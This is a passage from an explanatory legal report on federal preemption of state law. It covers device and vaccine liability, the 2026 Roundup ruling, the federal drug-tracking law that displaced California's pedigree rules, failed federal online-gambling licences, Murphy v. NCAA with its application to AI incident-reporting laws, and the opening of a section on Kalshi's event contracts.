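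A patient can still sue the maker of an approved device for violating FDA requirements. These claims are hard to bring, partly because the Court had already barred suits that accuse a company of deceiving the FDA. Democrats in Congress introduced a bill in 2009 to reverse *Riegel*, but it did not pass.

### Vaccines

Congress also protected vaccine makers by statute, but it set up a compensation program in return. In the early 1980s, parents began to sue over seizures and brain damage that they blamed on the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the middle of the decade, they were filing more than 200 suits a year. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

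The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave families another way to get compensation. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it prevents, goes into a federal fund. Families file a claim against the government in a special court and do not have to prove fault. If the child's injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court presumes the vaccine caused it. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings, lawyers' fees, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid out about $5 billion.

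Families have to use this process first. They can then reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the act blocks claims over unavoidable side effects of a vaccine that was properly made and labeled. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this provision bars every claim that a company should have designed a safer vaccine.

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures in 1992, at six months old, soon after a vaccination. The special court refused compensation, and her parents sued Wyeth, which had taken over the manufacturer. They lost six to two in the Supreme Court. Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling removed the main legal pressure on companies to improve their vaccine designs, because no regulator had the job of making them do so.

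Some families get nothing from the program, as the Bruesewitz case shows, and Congress did not tie the $250,000 limit to inflation. Even so, vaccine patients have a remedy that Debbie Schork did not. Congress replaced one way of getting compensation with another, in a market where the threat to supply was well documented.

### The Roundup decision of 2026

The federal pesticide statute, FIFRA, also has an express preemption clause, which bars states from imposing label requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court considered claims by Texas farmers whose peanut crop had suffered after they used a weedkiller. It held that states could enforce label duties equivalent to the federal ones.

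John Durnell of Missouri used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued its maker, Monsanto, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. However, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

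Monsanto's parent company, Bayer, faced thousands of similar lawsuits, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed killer* (2026). After the hearing, Bayer warned of "a patchwork of 50 different warning labels" in its *Post Durnell Argument Statements*. In 2022, the federal government told the Court that such suits could go ahead, but the Trump administration later supported Monsanto.

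On June 25, 2026, the Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA cannot approve a pesticide label without deciding that it contains every necessary warning. The manufacturer must then use that label and cannot add a cancer warning without the EPA's approval. Missouri law would have required the extra warning, so the state was adding to the federal requirements. Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel* because the preemption clause for medical devices is almost identical to the one for pesticides.

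Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that Missouri was only enforcing the federal rule. FIFRA forbids selling a pesticide without adequate warnings and provides that EPA registration is no defense to a violation. Jackson pointed to a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999. After finding that the product could leak onto users, the EPA penalized Monsanto for selling it without a warning on that label. The majority noted that, according to the government, the EPA does not bring such cases against companies that use an approved label.

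The penalty over the leaking product is hard to reconcile with that answer, and the dissent has the stronger argument from FIFRA's text. But the majority had a good reason to treat two nearly identical clauses alike. Jackson's reading would have let juries revisit almost any safety warning the EPA had already considered, which would have left little of the uniformity the clause is meant to provide.

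In its brief, Monsanto (2026) had also cited the generic drug cases and argued that it could not obey both laws. The majority did not need to decide that argument. The dissenters rejected it, partly because Monsanto could stop selling Roundup or apply for a new label, as Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) explains. The Court had rejected similar answers in *Bartlett* and *Mensing*.

After this ruling, clauses of this type preempt a state duty that matches the federal standard in general terms if an agency has applied that standard to a particular product and reached a different result. Reed Smith's *"Different from" and "in addition to" mean what they say* (2026) treats the decision as further proof that the presumption against preemption does not apply to express clauses in product suits. Kavanaugh acknowledged that states can still restrict or ban a pesticide.

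The law firm Dechert (2026) suggested that the reasoning extends to over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics, which are covered by similar clauses. But when Congress preempted some state rules on those products in 1997, it expressly preserved product liability suits. *Durnell* does not change the law for brand-name prescription drugs, because they still have no preemption clause and their makers can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change.

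### What lawsuits reveal about drug risks

Drug companies argue that an expert agency should make the final decision on warnings. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for all patients, while a jury sees one badly injured person and none of the people the drug has helped. Juries in different states can also demand different warnings, and doctors may miss the important warnings in a label that lists every remote danger. Breyer noted in *Wyeth v. Levine* that some critics say lawsuits can make drugs too expensive for people who need them.

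Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is the best example of that harm. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of the cost of defending lawsuits over birth defects. Later research found no good evidence that it caused them, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients in 2013. Pregnant women in the United States had no approved treatment for thirty years because of a risk that probably did not exist.

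But the argument for deferring to the FDA depends on the agency knowing what the company knows. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers had better information, especially about dangers that emerge after a drug goes on sale. In 2007 the FDA's own science advisers reported that the agency could not meet its existing responsibilities. Until that year, it could not order a company to change a drug's label after approval.

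Lawsuits can fill part of the gap because they force companies to hand over internal documents. In 2007 two Harvard doctors, Aaron Kesselheim and Jerry Avorn, reviewed prominent drug cases and found that litigation had uncovered questionable conduct by manufacturers and unpublished data about side effects. Because the cases were prominent, the review does not show how often this happens. Settlements can also keep the documents secret.

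Lawsuits seem better at exposing how a company handled a risk than at discovering the risk. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because its own trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. The lawsuits that followed uncovered documents showing how Merck had promoted the drug, including evidence that its staff had drafted articles for academics to sign. In Levine's case, Wyeth had told the FDA about the first amputation more than thirty years before her injury. The trial showed that neither the company nor the FDA had paid much attention to the safer method of giving the drug.

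In September 2009, six months after Levine won in the Supreme Court, the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on injectable promethazine. The agency did not credit the lawsuit, so the timing only suggests a connection. The warning covered both brand and generic versions, and came two years after Schork's injury.

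## How did a federal law replace California's drug-tracking rules?

Drug makers never won a general preemption clause against injury lawsuits, but in 2013 Congress gave them and their distributors an express clause covering the tracking of medicines between factory and pharmacy. The companies wanted it because California was about to enforce its own demanding tracking law.

A medicine can pass through several wholesalers before it reaches a pharmacy, and counterfeit or stolen drugs can enter the supply at each sale. In 2003, for example, a wholesaler recalled millions of tablets sold as the cholesterol drug Lipitor after counterfeits were found among them. The next year California enacted SB 1307. It barred wholesalers and pharmacies from trading prescription drugs after January 1, 2007 without a "pedigree," a record of where each drug was made and who had owned it since, according to California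 Healthline's *Schwarzenegger Signs Eight, Vetoes Seven Health-Related Bills*.

### How package-level tracking works

Under California's rules, a drug manufacturer would give every bottle its own serial number and electronic record. When it sold the bottle to a wholesaler, it would certify the sale in the record and send the record along. The wholesaler would add its own sale when it sold the bottle. A pharmacist could then look up the bottle and see every earlier owner, back to the factory. A counterfeit would either have no record or carry a number copied from a genuine bottle whose record showed it was somewhere else.

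Tracing drugs by lot, or production batch, is cheaper. All the bottles in a lot, which can number in the thousands, share one lot number, according to CHEManager's *U.S. Lawmakers Advance Bill on Prescription Drug Tracking*. A counterfeiter who copied a single label could sell any number of fakes under a genuine lot number.

Package-level tracking works only if each company can read the others' records, so California required a common data format that no company owned. Violators faced a $5,000 fine for each transaction, according to *California E-Pedigree Update* (2013), a presentation by Herold, the executive officer of the state's Board of Pharmacy. The board also planned to let wholesalers rely on the manufacturer's list of what was in a sealed case, as long as they scanned every package after opening the case.

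### Three postponements

The industry was not ready to meet the 2007 deadline. In 2006 the legislature moved it to 2009 and let the board extend it to 2011 if companies showed that they needed more time. Most large manufacturers, distributors and retailers told the board they needed the extension. In March 2008 the board reluctantly voted 12 to 0 to grant it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug tracing plan is delayed*.

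Legislators spent the rest of that session arguing over a further delay. One bill would have set up a task force, which a health law scholar quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Administration Ridley Thomas duel over drug safety* dismissed as "an excuse to do nothing." The bill that passed, by Senator Mark Ridley-Thomas, replaced the 2011 deadline with separate dates for manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies, from 2015 to 2017. In exchange, its supporters agreed to no more delays, and Ridley-Thomas recorded the agreement in a letter to the state Senate's journal, according to the California Board of Pharmacy's *Changes in Pharmacy Law for 2009* (2009).

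The same bill added a clause that would switch off California's tracking rules when a federal law "addressing pedigree or serialization measures" took effect (serialization means giving each package its own number). The clause would apply even if the federal law was less strict than California's or the federal tracking system was not yet running.

### The industry's national alternative

Companies could now escape California's deadlines by getting a federal law passed. Barlas told hospitals in *Track-and-Trace Drug Verification* (April 2011) that a national tracking requirement was coming "thanks to California."

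Manufacturers, wholesalers, logistics companies and pharmacies lobbied together as the Pharmaceutical Distribution Security Alliance. The alliance had more than 25 members, according to *PDSA Advocates for Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2013), a notice from Faegre Drinker, the law firm that advised it. In March 2012, a House subcommittee considered the alliance's plan to trace drugs by lot, according to the trade site Securing Industry.

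The alliance mainly argued that companies could not run a national supply chain under rules that differed by state. One supporter quoted in Vaczek's *Pharma industry seeks track-and-trace law* wanted above all to get rid of the "patchwork of state pedigree laws." Peggy Staver of Pfizer called the patchwork "unworkable" in *U.S. Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) and Product Traceability* (Staver 2015). A distributors' association argued in HIDA's *PDSA Urges Senate Support for Federal Traceability Legislation* that a uniform system would protect patients from counterfeits. Representative Joe Pitts, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, warned that overlapping rules could raise drug prices or cause shortages.

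Preemption was the alliance's "number one aim" and held it together when its members' interests clashed, according to Healthcare Packaging's *DQSA would replace the patchwork*. Avoiding a patchwork of state rules was a good reason to have one national standard, but it did not justify making that standard weaker than California's or starting it later.

Safety advocates wanted a national system too, but Allan Coukell of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, objected to tracing by lot. He argued in his *Testimony before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* that the industry plan would neither identify counterfeits nor lay the groundwork for a better system. Congressional negotiators failed to agree on tracking in 2012, so companies had to keep preparing for California's deadlines, as Pink Sheet's *Track-and-Trace Deal's Failure Leaves California In Control Of Agenda* reported.

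### The compromise of 2013

In June 2013 the House passed a bill to trace drugs by lot, although the FDA had asked for tracking by package, according to Brennan's *US House Passes Track-and-Trace Legislation to Secure Supply Chain* (2013). The Senate's bill would phase in tracking by package over ten years.

Lawmakers also disagreed about when state laws should end. At an April hearing, Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, said he was "deeply concerned" that the House bill would wipe out state requirements "on day one," according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US Congress Needs to Establish Firm T&T Timeline, Standards, Stakeholders Say* (2013). Representative Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, responded to calls for a firm timeline by noting that California had postponed its own. The FDA and House Democrats wanted state laws to stay in force at least until a national tracking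 system was fully working, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Congress considers legislation secure drug supply chain*.

Committee leaders from both chambers announced a deal on September 25, 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Security*. The critics won package-level tracking, but state rules would still end on the day the bill became law. The deal put tracking in the same act as new rules for compounding pharmacies, which mix their own drugs. Congress was under pressure to act because contaminated injections from one of these pharmacies had caused a meningitis outbreak in 2012 that killed more than 60 people. President Obama signed the act on November 27, 2013.

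The president of the main wholesalers' association called it one of the group's most significant accomplishments since its founding in 1876.

### What Congress displaced and what it kept

The *Drug Quality and Security Act* (US Congress, 2013) includes tracking provisions called the Drug Supply Chain Security Act. These bar states from keeping any tracing requirement "inconsistent with, more stringent than, or in addition to" the federal ones, which makes the federal standard a ceiling.

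California's own clause took effect the same day, and the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Changes in Pharmacy Law for 2014* (2014) announced that the state's tracking rules had become inoperative on November 27, 2013. Florida also lost the pedigree law it was already enforcing. The first tracing duties under the new act began in January 2015, so neither the state rules nor their replacements applied for about 13 months.

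States kept more of their power over licensing. They still license drug wholesalers, charge them fees and revoke licenses for violations of state law. But Congress displaced state licensing standards on matters the federal standards cover, and gave the FDA two years to write those standards. In 2018, when the standards were more than two years late, FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said Congress had meant to preempt every state licensing law that was not identical to federal law, according to Pink Sheet's *Gottlieb* (2018). The FDA did not propose any standards until February 2022.

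Congress phased in federal tracking over ten years. From January 2015, manufacturers had to pass on sales records, which could be on paper, identifying each drug by lot. They also had to trade only with authorized companies, quarantine suspect drugs, and notify the FDA within 24 hours of confirming a fake. From November 2017, they had to mark each package with a unique number. Electronic tracing of individual packages was due on November 27, 2023.

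Even the finished federal system does less than California's would have. California's system would have kept a record of every sale with each bottle. Under the federal system, each seller passes on only the details of its own sale, so a pharmacist receiving a routine delivery does not see all the earlier owners. Companies reconstruct the full chain only if a regulator, or a company investigating a suspect drug, asks for it.

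### The two timetables

The FDA then extended the federal deadlines. It gave manufacturers an extra year to number their packages, and in August 2023 it delayed enforcement of electronic tracing until November 2024, calling the extra year a "stabilization period." Companies that had begun connecting their systems by then received further exemptions, which expired at different times in 2025.

The FDA gave more time to small pharmacies, those whose owners employ 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. It first exempted them until November 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*. On August 6, 2026, it added another year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*.

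The table compares California's deadlines with the federal ones. The last column gives the delay, to the nearest month, from California's final date to the end of the FDA's extensions.

| Requirement | California | Federal act | After FDA extensions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers number all packages | January 2016 (half by January 2015) | November 2017 | November 2018 | 2 years 11 months |
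| Manufacturers send electronic records for each package | January 2016 (half by January 2015) | November 2023 | May 2025 | 9 years 5 months |
| Wholesalers receive and pass on those records | July 2016 | November 2023 | August 2025 | 9 years 2 months |
| Larger pharmacies receive them | July 2017 | November 2023 | November 2025 | 8 years 5 months |
| Small pharmacies receive them | July 2017 | November 2023 | November 2027 | 10 years 5 months |

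Congress caused most of this delay by choosing a ten-year schedule. For wholesalers, the act accounts for about seven years and five months, and the FDA's extensions added the rest. The FDA granted small pharmacies extensions partly because a study was late. Congress wanted an independent assessment, due by May 2022, of whether these pharmacies could afford the technology. The FDA was still collecting survey answers for it in September 2026, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Postal's *DSCSA Update* reports that the independent pharmacists' association had lobbied for relief for more than ten years.

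### Was the trade worth it?

These figures assume that California would have met its deadlines, which is doubtful. The state had already postponed them three times, and many companies were not ready for electronic tracing even in 2023. But California's plans were further along this time. The state's board expected final approval of its first detailed regulations by late October 2013, though it was still drafting the rules on sealed cases. Manufacturers such as Johnson & Johnson were already putting serial numbers on packages to comply. Manufacturers would probably have started close to on time, but the 2017 date for pharmacies looks much less certain.

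It is also hard to say how many people the delay harmed. In February 2012 the FDA warned 19 medical practices, most of them in California, that they might have bought counterfeit vials of the cancer drug Avastin. The fakes contained none of the active ingredient. But the practices had bought from a foreign supplier, and tracking does little to protect patients whose doctors buy outside the normal supply chain.

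The federal law has clear advantages over California's rules, which covered only drugs sold in that state. Most other states had nothing comparable. Manufacturers must now number nearly every prescription package in the country, and one regulator can trace a bad batch across state lines. The law protects people in states that had not passed such rules, but Californians probably got this protection several years later than they would have under their own state's rules.

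Congress could have avoided much of that loss by leaving state laws in force until the federal system worked, as the FDA and House Democrats requested. Companies would have had to meet California's rules first and adapt to the federal ones later, but much of that work would have served both systems because California had based its serial numbers on the FDA's format. Keeping state law in force would also have given the industry a reason to get the federal system running on schedule, because without it, companies that wanted more time had to persuade only the FDA.

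### How much California's deadline achieved

California's tracking rules never took effect, but they changed federal law. Their deadline led the industry to turn to Congress, a pattern DeShazo and Freeman called defensive preemption. Packaging World's *U.S. House passes track-and-trace bill* noted that the federal bill would give packagers two to three more years than California's first deadline. California's approach probably also made the federal law stronger, because the alliance had proposed tracing by lot, but Congress required the package-level tracking that California had adopted first.

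But California's deadline was not enough to pass a federal bill in 2012, even though companies already knew they would have to comply by 2015. The meningitis outbreak probably helped the 2013 bill pass, because the bill was part of an act that the outbreak had made urgent.

California's switch-off clause weakened its bargaining position, because even a weak federal law would have ended the state's rules. The legislature could have strengthened that position while Congress was negotiating by having the clause take effect only once a federal system was working. That change could not have saved the rules after November 27, 2013, when the federal act displaced them.

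## Why did online gambling companies never get a federal licence?

Drug makers and their distributors got Congress to replace California's tracking rules with a national system, but Congress never created the federal licence that online poker and casino companies wanted. It would have let them take bets across the country, overriding many state bans. The companies had more success asking states to legalize online gambling one at a time.

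### Federal law has mostly backed the states

By the end of the nineteenth century, most of the country had banned gambling, and the states later loosened their bans at different speeds. New Jersey allowed betting on horse races during the Depression, church bingo in 1953, a state lottery in 1970 and casinos in Atlantic City after a vote in 1976. Congress usually supported each state's choice. Running a gambling business, for example, is a federal crime only if it breaks state or local law. The Supreme Court described this approach in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a case about sports betting in New Jersey.

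The Wire Act of 1961 bars betting businesses from using phone lines or other wires to send sports bets, or information that helps people place them, across state lines. An exception lets them send betting information between two states where the betting is legal. The exception does not cover the bets themselves, according to a passage that a federal appeals court quoted in *United States v. James v. McDonough*. A Nevada bookmaker therefore cannot take a sports bet by phone from another state, even one where sports betting is legal.

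The Justice Department long maintained that the Wire Act also covered online poker and casino games, even after a federal appeals court disagreed in 2002. Many websites got around this by operating from abroad, so in 2006 Congress targeted their payments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and it required regulators to make banks block those payments.

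Under the 2006 act, whether a bet was unlawful depended on other federal laws and on the law of the state where someone placed or received it. Congress wrote in the act's opening section, *Congressional findings and purpose*, that nothing in the act should be read as "altering, limiting, or extending" federal or state law. Banks had to work out for themselves which payments to block.

Two exceptions in the 2006 act later became important. One covered bets made within a single state under that state's rules, as long as the state required checks on customers' age and location. The other covered fantasy sports, in which players pick imaginary teams of real athletes and compete on the athletes' statistics. The organizer had to fix the prizes in advance, and results had to depend mainly on skill and on more than one real game. Fantasy companies cited this exception as evidence that their contests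 were legal, but it protected them only from the 2006 act, and states could still treat the contests as illegal gambling.

### Three proposals for a federal license

Poker companies had a particular reason to want a national market. Players compete against one another, so a site needs thousands of them to fill its tables at all hours and stakes, more than a small state can supply.

Representative Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, introduced the broadest bill in 2009. The Treasury would have issued five-year licenses for online gambling, though not for sports betting. Companies would have had to pass background checks and keep out minors. The bill generally excluded anyone who had knowingly taken illegal online bets since the 2006 act, a serious problem for the offshore poker sites that already had American customers.

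A federal licence would have given a company a "complete defense" against prosecution under state law, according to the House Financial Services Committee's report on the bill, *Internet Gambling Regulation, Consumer Protection, and Enforcement Act* (2010). A state could have kept licensed sites out only if its governor notified the federal government. Washington State, for example, had made online gambling a felony in 2006, but licensed companies could have taken bets there if the governor had sent no notice by the end of the legislature's next full session. The state could have opted out later, but the opt-out would not have taken effect until a later January.

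Representative Joe Baca, a California Democrat, proposed reversing the default so that companies would need each state's consent. The committee rejected the amendment 37 to 22, then approved the bill 41 to 22 on July 28, 2010. It also changed the bill to meet some tribal concerns, for example by letting tribes go online without renegotiating their casino agreements with states, according to Indianz.Com's *House committee approves measure to regulate Internet gaming* (2010).

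Representative Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill limited to poker in June 2011. Card Player's *A Closer Look at Barton's Bill* (2011) reports that states would be included automatically but could opt out, and that only established casinos, race tracks and similar businesses could get the first licenses. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Internet Gambling Prohibition, Poker Consumer Protection, and Strengthening UIGEA Act of 2011* (2011), set a penalty of up to five years in prison for unlicensed operators. Online gambling within a state would be exempt only if the state had already licensed it when the bill became law, or if it was a lottery.

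In 2012 Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, and Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, drafted another poker bill. Kyl had long opposed online gambling, and their compromise would have legalized online poker while banning most other online games. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Details of proposed online gaming bill emerge* reports that licenses would have gone at first to established casinos and makers of gambling machines.

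| Proposal | Who would issue licenses | How a state could keep licensed sites out | What else states would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, 2009–2010 | Treasury | Governor sends notice | Power to prosecute licensed companies, unless the state opted out |
| Barton, 2011 | State agencies approved by the Commerce Department | Opt out | Power to start licensing online casino games |
| Reid and Kyl, 2012 | State or tribal regulators, with a new federal office | Do nothing | Power to start licensing online casino games or slot-style lottery games |

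The default determined how many states a company could start with. Under the Reid-Kyl draft, a state would join by passing a law that legalized online poker, and only Nevada and Delaware had one, according to Ifrah Law's *Reid-Kyl Bill Would Legalize Online Poker at Federal Level* (2012). A company would have started with those two states, rather than with every state whose governor had not objected, as under Frank's rule.

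### Who stopped them

The full House never voted on Frank's bill. Republicans won the House that November, and Spencer Bachus, who had voted against the bill in committee, became the committee's chair. Barton's bill never left committee, and Reid and Kyl never formally introduced theirs.

In December 2011 the Justice Department reversed its position and concluded that the Wire Act covered only sports betting. New York and Illinois had asked about selling lottery tickets online, but the answer also removed the main federal obstacle to online poker and casino games within a state. By September 2012, 16 states were moving to allow some kind of online gambling, including new lottery games, and a federal bill now threatened their plans.

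State lotteries objected most directly. The Reid-Kyl draft would have let them sell tickets online but not offer games that resembled slot machines. GamblingCompliance (2012) reported that lottery directors from seven states planned to lobby against these limits that December, with the casino industry's trade association on the other side.

The National Governors Association also criticized the draft. In a letter to congressional leaders, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Governors Leave Online Gaming Regs to States* (2012), it stressed that states used gambling revenue for schools, veterans and older people. The revenue expected from going online was small. Delaware projected $3.75 million in its first half year, and Iowa estimated between $3 million and $13 million a year. But the draft also limited how the lotteries could develop.

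Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, supported the draft, arguing that the internet was "borderless" and states could not regulate it alone. Nevada had already licensed operators and stood to gain the most. The draft imposed a 16 percent charge on operators and gave 30 percent of the proceeds to the states that issued the licenses. Massachusetts's treasurer complained that the draft would effectively limit the market to companies with a presence in Nevada, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Playing the Odds*.

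Tribes, whose casinos took in about $27 billion a year, mostly wanted the subject dropped. But *Internet poker bill might be good for tribes* (Palermo, 2012) reported that some tribal lobbyists privately liked the summary of the Reid-Kyl bill, including one who called it "excellent."

Casino owners disagreed about online gambling. Companies such as Caesars wanted a national poker market, but Sheldon Adelson, who ran Las Vegas Sands, opposed all online gambling. Adelson later backed a bill to reverse the Justice Department's 2011 opinion, but that bill also failed. In 2014 the casino trade association stopped taking a position on online gambling because its members were so divided.

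*United States iGaming Regulation Left To The States* (Parikh and Staudenmaier, 2013) identifies the states as the biggest opponents of the Reid-Kyl draft. That is probably right for 2012, but state opposition is a weaker explanation for the failure of Frank's bill in 2010, because the bill exempted lotteries and the states did not yet have the Justice Department's opinion. Frank's bill also ran out of time and did not have enough Republican votes.

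Online gambling also did not fit the earlier pattern of defensive preemption, because state rules were not becoming stricter. The companies had faced state bans from the start, and by 2012 some states were offering to lift them. A company could then get a licence from a state that wanted the tax revenue, without waiting for Congress.

### The campaign in the states

Companies quickly turned to state governments. Spending on lobbying Congress over online gambling fell 40 percent in the first quarter of 2013, to $2.3 million. Nevada's first legal poker site opened that April, and poker and casino sites opened in Delaware and New Jersey in November.

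States were slow to legalize online casinos after that. By the end of 2025, seven had them: Connecticut, Delaware, Michigan, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and West Virginia. Nevada allowed only online poker. Because they had too few poker players, several states agreed to let their players compete against each other online. Nevada and Delaware signed the first agreement in 2014, and by 2025 six states belonged to it. In 2018 the Justice Department returned to its broad reading of the Wire Act, which put these agreements at risk. New Hampshire's lottery sued, and a federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2021.

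Fantasy sports companies moved faster. In November 2015, after FanDuel and DraftKings had advertised heavily that year, New York's attorney general ordered them to stop taking bets from New Yorkers, calling their daily contests illegal gambling. The companies could not use the 2006 act to override the state's law, so they asked the legislature to legalize the contests. It did so in August 2016, making New York one of eight states to pass such laws that year. About twenty states had done so by the end of 2018.

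Legal sports betting spread much further. By the end of 2025, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed it, and about 30 of those states allowed it online. FanDuel and DraftKings, which already had millions of fantasy customers, became the two largest operators. The state-by-state route was expensive because a company needs a licence in each state, must check that every customer is inside the state's borders, and pays whatever tax the state sets. New York takes 51 percent of online sports betting revenue. But this route let the companies operate legally in most states after they had failed to get a federal licence from Congress.

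### New Jersey's challenge to the federal ban

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred states from licensing or authorizing sports betting until New Jersey defeated it in court. Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey, a former basketball star, had argued that the act would protect the integrity of sports. Congress let Nevada and three other states keep the sports gambling they already had. It also gave New Jersey one year to legalize sports betting in Atlantic City, but the state did not do so.

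The act allowed the attorney general and sports organizations to sue a state that authorized sports betting, or a business that took bets under that state's law, but it did not make sports betting a federal crime.

By 2011 Atlantic City faced stiff competition from casinos in other states, and New Jersey's voters amended the state constitution. The state authorized sports betting in 2012, but the college sports association and professional leagues sued and won. During that case, the federal government told the Supreme Court that New Jersey remained free to repeal its old ban "in whole or in part."

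In 2014, New Jersey repealed its ban on sports betting, but only for people 21 or older betting at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos, and not on games involving the state's own college teams. The sports leagues sued again. A federal appeals court ruled that the selective repeal amounted to an authorization, but declined to say when a partial repeal becomes one.

The Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey in May 2018. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that sports betting was illegal in nearly every state in 1992, so repealing a ban gave businesses permission to operate. The act therefore stopped legislatures from changing their own laws. Seven justices agreed that this broke the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from giving orders to state legislatures.

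The Court had developed the rule in two cases. In 1992 it struck down a law that pushed states to regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed, and in 1997 it struck down a requirement that local police check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. The leagues argued that those laws had ordered states to do something, while the sports betting act only told them what not to do. Alito called the distinction "empty." He imagined Congress ordering states with legal sports betting to ban it and the rest to keep their bans, and he saw no good reason why the first order would intrude on the states more than the second.

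Alito also gave practical reasons for the rule, arguing that voters should know whether to blame Congress or their state for a law they dislike, and that Congress should have to pay for its own policies. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the 1992 act would cost the federal government nothing, because the states did the work.

### The test for valid preemption

The leagues also defended the act as ordinary preemption. The Court answered that every form of preemption must meet two requirements. Congress must be using a power the Constitution gives it, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the provision must be "best read as one that regulates private actors," either by restricting what they may do or by giving them a right.

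A federal law's wording alone does not decide whether it is an order to state legislatures. The airline deregulation statute, for example, provides that no state shall "enact or enforce" the laws it displaces, which looks like such an order. Alito read it as giving airlines a federal right to set their own prices and routes, subject only to federal rules. An airline can use that right as a defense when a state sues it.

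The provision on state authorization failed this test because it neither gave betting companies a right to operate nor prohibited them from operating. A company that opened a sports book without state permission would not have violated it.

A separate section of the act did restrict private companies, banning them from running sports betting "pursuant to" state law. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor would have left that section in force, but the majority struck down the whole act. Standing alone, the section would have made betting illegal under federal law only where a state had legalized it, and Alito doubted that Congress wanted such a strange result. Breyer replied, plausibly, that Congress may have meant the section as a backup in case the orders to states failed.

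### Two clauses on AI

The same test would apply if Congress tried to displace the hypothetical 72-hour law on reporting AI incidents. Suppose Congress passed this clause:

- "Every state that requires AI developers to report incidents shall repeal that requirement."

The clause is an order to state legislatures. It gives developers no right, so a developer would still owe the state a report until the legislature acted. It would almost certainly fail. Congress could get the result it wanted by writing this clause instead:

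- "A developer that reports an incident to the federal AI office within 15 days has no duty to report it to any state."

This clause gives developers a right, and selling AI models nationwide is interstate commerce, so it would almost certainly pass. The state would not have to repeal its law, but if its attorney general sued a developer for missing the 72-hour deadline, the developer could show the court its federal report and win.

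A clause saying that "no state may enforce" its AI laws, like the one in the moratorium that the House passed in 2025, falls between these examples. A court would probably read it like the airline clause, as giving developers a right to operate free of those laws. *Murphy* is therefore a weak basis for challenging a carefully drafted federal AI law, though it does require Congress to regulate what companies may do rather than tell state legislatures what they may pass.

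### How Congress could have rewritten the ban

Only Congress could replace the 1992 act, and Alito wrote for the Court that it "can regulate sports gambling directly." A new law could make it illegal for anyone to run a sports betting business, and federal officials would have to enforce it at federal expense. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that Congress could ban betting that stayed within one state, but no other justice joined his opinion.

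Congress could also ban sports betting except under state licenses that met federal standards, because it may make a state's power to regulate an activity depend on following such standards (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Supreme Court had approved a similar arrangement for surface coal mining, in which each state could run a program that met federal requirements or leave regulation to the federal government. Congress could instead have given companies a federal license with a right to operate nationwide. Frank's bill would probably have passed the Court's test, because it gave licensed companies a defense against state prosecution.

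Senators Orrin Hatch and Chuck Schumer proposed federal minimum standards for sports betting in December 2018. In 2024 and again in 2025, Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill that would require states to get federal approval for their betting programs. Neither proposal reached a vote. By then most states were taxing sports betting, which gave them a reason to resist federal control.

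## Can prediction markets use derivatives law against state gambling law?

Online poker and casino companies never got a federal license that would override state gambling bans. Kalshi, a New York exchange for trading on future events, argues that it already has one. In 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licensed Kalshi as a "designated contract market," the legal term for a regulated futures exchange. The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over futures and swaps traded on these exchanges. Kalshi argues that its contracts on sports results are swaps, and that states therefore cannot apply their gambling laws to them.

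Four federal appeals courts ruled on this argument between April and November 2026. Kalshi won the first case and lost the next three.

### What Kalshi sells

An event contract pays a fixed amount, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract on Tampa Bay beating Carolina at football costs 60 cents. One customer pays 60 cents for "yes" and another pays 40 cents for "no." Whoever is right collects the dollar, and Kalshi charges a fee. The price changes as people trade, and customers can sell their contracts before the game ends. A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet, while Kalshi matches its customers with other traders, including professional firms.

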